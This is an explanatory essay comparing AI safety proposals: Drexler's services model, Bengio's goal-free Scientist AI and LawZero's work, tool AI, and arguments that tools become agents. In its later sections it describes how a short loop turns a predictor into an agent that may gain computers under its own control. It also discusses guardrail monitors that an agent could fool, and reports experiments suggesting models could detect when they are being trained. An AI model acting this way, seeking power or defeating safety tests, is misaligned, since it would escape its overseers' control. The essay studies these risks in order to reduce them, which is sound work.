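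Drexler gives a separate answer for AI research, where people can set goals and monitor results without taking part in every step. But he limits this argument to basic technology, such as better algorithms, and says that products with direct effects on the world raise different concerns. His argument therefore doesn't address Carlsmith's objection about companies.

### Other doubts about the services model

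In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo considers Drexler's ideas important but is sceptical of many of his conclusions. Alexander is undecided, and raises the problem of tasks with few past examples to learn from, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People approach these with common sense drawn from many other subjects. According to Alexander, Drexler agrees that such tasks may need systems with broad world models that can learn as they go, but says these would still be services and needn't be agents.

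Alexander also wonders whether agents might be easier to train. A developer who wants a good general reasoner might train it in simulated worlds. This training resembles the evolution that gave people their drives, so it could produce an agent even if nobody set out to build one.

Alexander also raises a worry from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that services will be better at goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, than at vague ones, such as giving customers real value. This could happen in Carlsmith's four-part company, where the predictor scores plans by their earnings and every other human concern matters only if it makes the judges reject a plan.

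Drexler concedes that advanced services would make it easier to build a dangerous general agent, and he thinks people probably will build one unless someone prevents it. He hopes that by then, defenders will have superhuman services for security and strategic advice. This partly answers MIRI's objection that a safe system does nothing to stop other developers, but it works only if the defenders get these services first and use them well.

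### The forecast after large language models

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions. In his 2018 talk, Drexler doubted that it made sense to train one system on everything, and asked what reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and robot tennis. Language models have since learned a good deal about the first two by being trained to predict the next word.

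Alexander's version of the forecast has proved less accurate. He wrote that people could no more ask a service that ran presidential campaigns to design a rocket than they could ask Photoshop to run a spreadsheet. Anyone can now ask the same language model for help with campaigns and rocket design.

After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler reviewed his report and judged that its abstract model still fitted quite well. Developers and users give general models narrow roles through instructions and extra training. Developers were also using language models to write training data for other language models, a simple case of services helping to build services.

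But he conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument about complexity, because they show how one system can have many abilities. He also thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent would be more valuable than an equally capable set of task-focused ones. He did not find it reassuring that language models lack goals of their own, because a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also play a dangerous agent.

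In Drexler's 2019 proposal, the services had general ability as a collection, but most individual services were supposed to lack most skills. His defence gives up that limit, which is important to the question of capability. If every service is the same general model with different instructions, each has nearly all the skills and only its role is narrow.

### One general model in many roles

Many current products use a general model as a coordinator. It divides a job into parts and gives each part to a sub-agent, which is often another copy of the same model with its own instructions. The coordinator resembles the fourth system in Carlsmith's company. This arrangement has several features that Drexler wanted. Each sub-agent has a limited task and sees only part of the information. Developers train and upgrade the model separately from its use, and they can record the messages between the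 agents for people to read.

The main difference is that Carlsmith's legal checker couldn't run the company by itself, while a sub-agent that checks contracts can often also write code, bargain with suppliers and draft a strategy. Withholding the company's plans from the sub-agent limits its information about this job, but doesn't remove what it learned in training about money and institutions. Copies of one model are also poor checks on each other because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

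Project Vend's AI chief executive shows that even the supervisor in such a product can be an AI. Drexler would have wanted a person to make at least the strategic choices.

A developer could move closer to the original proposal by giving sub-agents fewer abilities. Each sub-agent could be a small model trained for one task. It could also be a copy of a model with removable modules, like the one Roland's team built, run without the modules its job doesn't need. The coordinator is much harder to limit this way because it has to understand the business and plan the work.

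## Bengio's proposal for a scientist AI without goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a Turing Award winner, proposes building AI systems without goals of their own, rather than limiting what they know. His "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely statements are to be true, including statements about what would happen if someone took a particular action, but it would not choose actions itself.

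### Theories, questions and probabilities

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide the system into two parts. A world model forms theories about what caused the available observations, and gives each theory a probability. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates the probability of Y by averaging over the theories:

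P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose a pump has stopped, and the world model gives a 70 percent probability to a blocked filter and 30 percent to a burnt-out motor. If cleaning the filter restarts the pump 90 percent of the time when the filter is blocked, and never when the motor is burnt out, the probability that cleaning it will work is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0, or 63 percent.

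The inference machine keeps no memory from one question to the next, and neither part has lasting goals. Bengio and his co-authors think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of it. The Scientist AI is intelligent, but it has no goals and can act only by reporting probabilities.

An ordinary language model learns to continue text as its writer would, and may pick up the writers' drives as a result. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes relabelling most of the training text as records of who claimed what. An advertisement that calls a medicine safe would be recorded as the manufacturer's claim, and the system would estimate separately whether the medicine is safe. The researchers specify what this relabelling must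 achieve but don't yet have a finished algorithm for it.

They also require that training never reward the system for the effects of its predictions, because a forecast can make itself true. If a trusted system puts a bank's chance of failure at 90 percent, customers may withdraw their money and the bank may fail, while it might have survived a forecast of 2 percent. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a system with preferences could choose between them to steer events. The 2025 paper suggests making predictions about an imagined world in which the system has no influence. In the 2026 version, separate code chooses among such forecasts by written rules that people can inspect.

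The main mathematical result in the 2026 paper is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Among the predictors that training could start from, R is the largest share that are dangerous at any given level of error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, and C to be small because training doesn't reward finding them. Both expectations are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a real system.

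### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop the idea, as TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports. It began with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio aimed to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

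By late 2026, LawZero had published the safety argument, a non-technical overview and some experiments on existing language models. In one experiment, researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion weights during one sentence, and the models could identify which sentence it was, often with perfect accuracy. Because some training methods cause similar disturbances, a model might be able to detect when it is in training, which would be a problem for any safety test that depends on it being unable to.

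LawZero's list of research does not include a working Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale. So it is still unknown whether such a system would predict as well as an ordinary language model of the same size.

### Tool AI and Aguirre's three properties

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed an earlier version of this idea in 2011 and called it "tool AI". His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. In Karnofsky's terms, a tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim and displays the answer, while an agent calculates the action and then carries it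 out. He found this distinction reassuring because programmers can separate the two steps and leave out the second.

The post *Tools want to become agents* points to a problem with asking a tool AI for the best plan. A good plan makes full use of the owner's resources, and the AI itself is one of the most useful, so the tool might recommend that its owner let it act. The Scientist AI wouldn't recommend anything, but if someone asked how likely that plan was to succeed, it might truthfully give a high probability.

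In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a broader rule that no single system should combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car has autonomy without generality, and AlphaFold has great skill in a single subject. A Scientist AI would be general and intelligent but would have no autonomy. All three would count as what Aguirre, like Karnofsky, calls tools, provided people can control them.

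These ways of staying within Aguirre's rule have very different effects on what a system can do. AlphaFold lacks generality and can't plan a theft however anyone uses it, because it represents only proteins and other molecules. A general system without autonomy may still contain thorough knowledge of how theft works.

### Turning a predictor into a planner

Suppose the owner of a shop wants $10,000 in the bank by December. A predictor estimates the chance of this at 0.2 if the shop keeps its present supplier, 0.5 if it bargains for a discount and 0.7 if it switches to a cheaper supplier. The predictor has no preference among the three. A programmer could then write a short loop:

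1. List the available actions.
2. Ask the predictor for the chance of reaching the goal under each one.
3. Carry out the action with the highest chance.
4. Add the result to the next question and start again.

On the first pass, the program switches suppliers. It now plans in Carlsmith's sense, because it uses a model of the world to choose actions for their effects. The loop supplies the goal, the means to act and a memory. Each new question includes the record so far, so the predictor can help run a shop for a year even if it retains nothing between questions.

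The first step, listing the possible actions, is probably the hardest, because a shopkeeper could send any of millions of emails. But the programmer can get a list by asking the predictor what a skilled manager would be likely to do next. LawZero's design also has a part that generates ideas for the predictor to assess.

A predictor that had learned only correlations would be a poor planner. Shops often cut prices when they are already in trouble, so such a predictor might predict that a price cut would lower a shop's bank balance even where it would help. The Scientist AI would avoid this mistake because its theories are about causes, which would make it good at planning as well as science.

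The programmer can change the goal without retraining anything. If the goal's text becomes "this program controls a second server", the same predictor and loop will plan for that. Even the original goal of reaching $10,000 could lead the program to rent more computers under its own control, if that raised the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.8. The four-part company similarly let its planning system approve its own spending.

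Bengio and colleagues recognise in the 2025 paper that someone could turn their system into an agent in this way, deliberately or by accident. The 2026 safety argument doesn't cover agents built around the predictor. LawZero also expects that its own system will need to take some actions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) assigns searches and tool use to separate code that people can audit.

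The proposal therefore separates usefulness from goals much more than from capability. A predictor good enough to help with economics, computer security and politics may have all the knowledge needed to seek power. Adding a loop to turn it into an agent takes no data or further training, whereas undoing a biology filter takes both, even if the computing costs less than $100.

*llms as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that good planners without goals could make later agents more dangerous, because those agents would have excellent planning from the start. It suggests slowing work on such planners and speeding up work on agents, so that agents arrive while planning is still weak. This suggestion is the opposite of Bengio's advice and makes sense only if people will build powerful agents regardless.

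Removing the goals would still be valuable. If Bengio's method works, a predictor without a loop would do nothing on its own, and people could read the goal of any loop they built around it. They would be more likely to notice a bad goal there than one encoded in billions of weights.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that buyers will prefer agents because agents earn more and learn better.

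The argument about earnings starts with the delay caused by human checks. If they account for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the overall speed. Competitors who drop the checks have no such limit. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess contests between teams that each combined people and computers, people once helped by choosing among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, Gwern writes, wins increasingly came from exploiting the human players' mistakes. Most customers also want the result itself rather than advice on how to get it.

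The argument about learning is that an agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose an engineer wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 at which a part fails. Testing random temperatures would take roughly a thousand attempts. If each test halves the remaining range, ten are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The advantage can be even greater for long tasks. A collection of random robot-arm movements may contain no successful grip, so a system that only studies the collection has no example of success to learn from. An agent can improve by repeating its best attempt with slight variations.

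Gwern also offers a proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can choose only to answer questions. This is true of the best possible systems, given enough data, but it doesn't account for the cost of training them or the harm from accidents. Language models also gained much of their knowledge by predicting existing text, before reinforcement learning trained them to act. A pure predictor would probably fall furthest behind agents on tasks that people have seldom described in writing.

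Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can help design experiments without being an agent. It can estimate how much each possible test would reveal, and scientists can run the most informative one. This would recover much of the benefit in the engineer's example, but it would help the robot less, because the robot needs thousands of quick attempts. The ban on rewarding predictions for their effects also has a drawback, because the results of using the system can enter its training only later, as ordinary data for a new version.

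*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because customers want it. Bengio also says that most leading laboratories still favour agents for quick profits and lower costs, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

### Checking agents and restricting the loop

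Part of Bengio's answer to this pressure is to accept that companies will build agents and use the Scientist AI as a guardrail on them. The agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance that it will cause harm, and a program blocks the action if the chance is too high. An automatic check could be much faster than a human one, which would reduce the disadvantage Gwern describes.

The 2026 paper has a similar rule for the predictor's own answers. The odds of harm if the system answers are divided by the odds if it doesn't, and the system withholds the answer if the natural logarithm of that ratio exceeds a threshold. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an answer raises the chance of harm from 1 to 3 percent, the odds roughly triple and the logarithm is about 1.1. If it raises the chance from 40 to 60 percent, the odds rise by a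 factor of 2.25 and the logarithm is about 0.8. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold the first answer and give the second, although the second adds ten times as much risk. A developer would need a lower threshold or an additional limit for situations that are already dangerous.

Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, or the agent could fool it. The guardrail also needs information about how theft, deception and attempts to gain power work in order to recognise plans that involve them. A developer therefore can't filter this information out of the Scientist AI without making it a worse guardrail.

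A guardrail doesn't protect against someone who obtains the predictor and runs it without one. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures aren't enough, and call for security around the system as well as laws and treaties. If the predictor stays on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse to connect it to payment systems or email, and can look for long series of questions that suggest a loop. Loops are hard to identify this way because a scientist comparing a hundred possible experiments may ask a similar series.

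Aguirre would make developers who combine the three properties strictly liable for any harm, and give some legal protection to those who keep to more limited systems. He would also cap the computing power used to run AI, which would restrict loops that query it huge numbers of times. Such rules have to cover customers as well as developers, because a customer can add the autonomy that a developer left out. Bengio now wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

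### Work for a predictor and work for an agent

Bengio told TIME that people don't need agents to enjoy the rewards of AI. How true that is depends on how much of a job is judging rather than doing.

| Job | What a pure predictor could do | What someone else must do |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance and lending | Estimate the risk of a claim or default | Set the terms |
| Medicine | Rate possible diagnoses and treatments | Examine and treat the patient |
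| Drug research | Rate candidate drugs and experiments | Run the experiments |
| Programming | Estimate whether a change will work | Write, run and revise the code |
| Running a shop | Forecast sales and compare suppliers | Order, bargain and answer complaints |
| Driving | Predict what other road users will do | Steer and brake |

A predictor would do most of the difficult work in the first three jobs, and people already do the rest. In the last three, it would be part of a system that acts, or it would advise a person who acts.

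The burden of keeping a person involved varies just as much. A drug trial leaves plenty of time for human review, and Drexler argues that strategy does too. A shop sends messages all day, and an owner who had to approve each one would still do much of the work the AI was supposed to take over.
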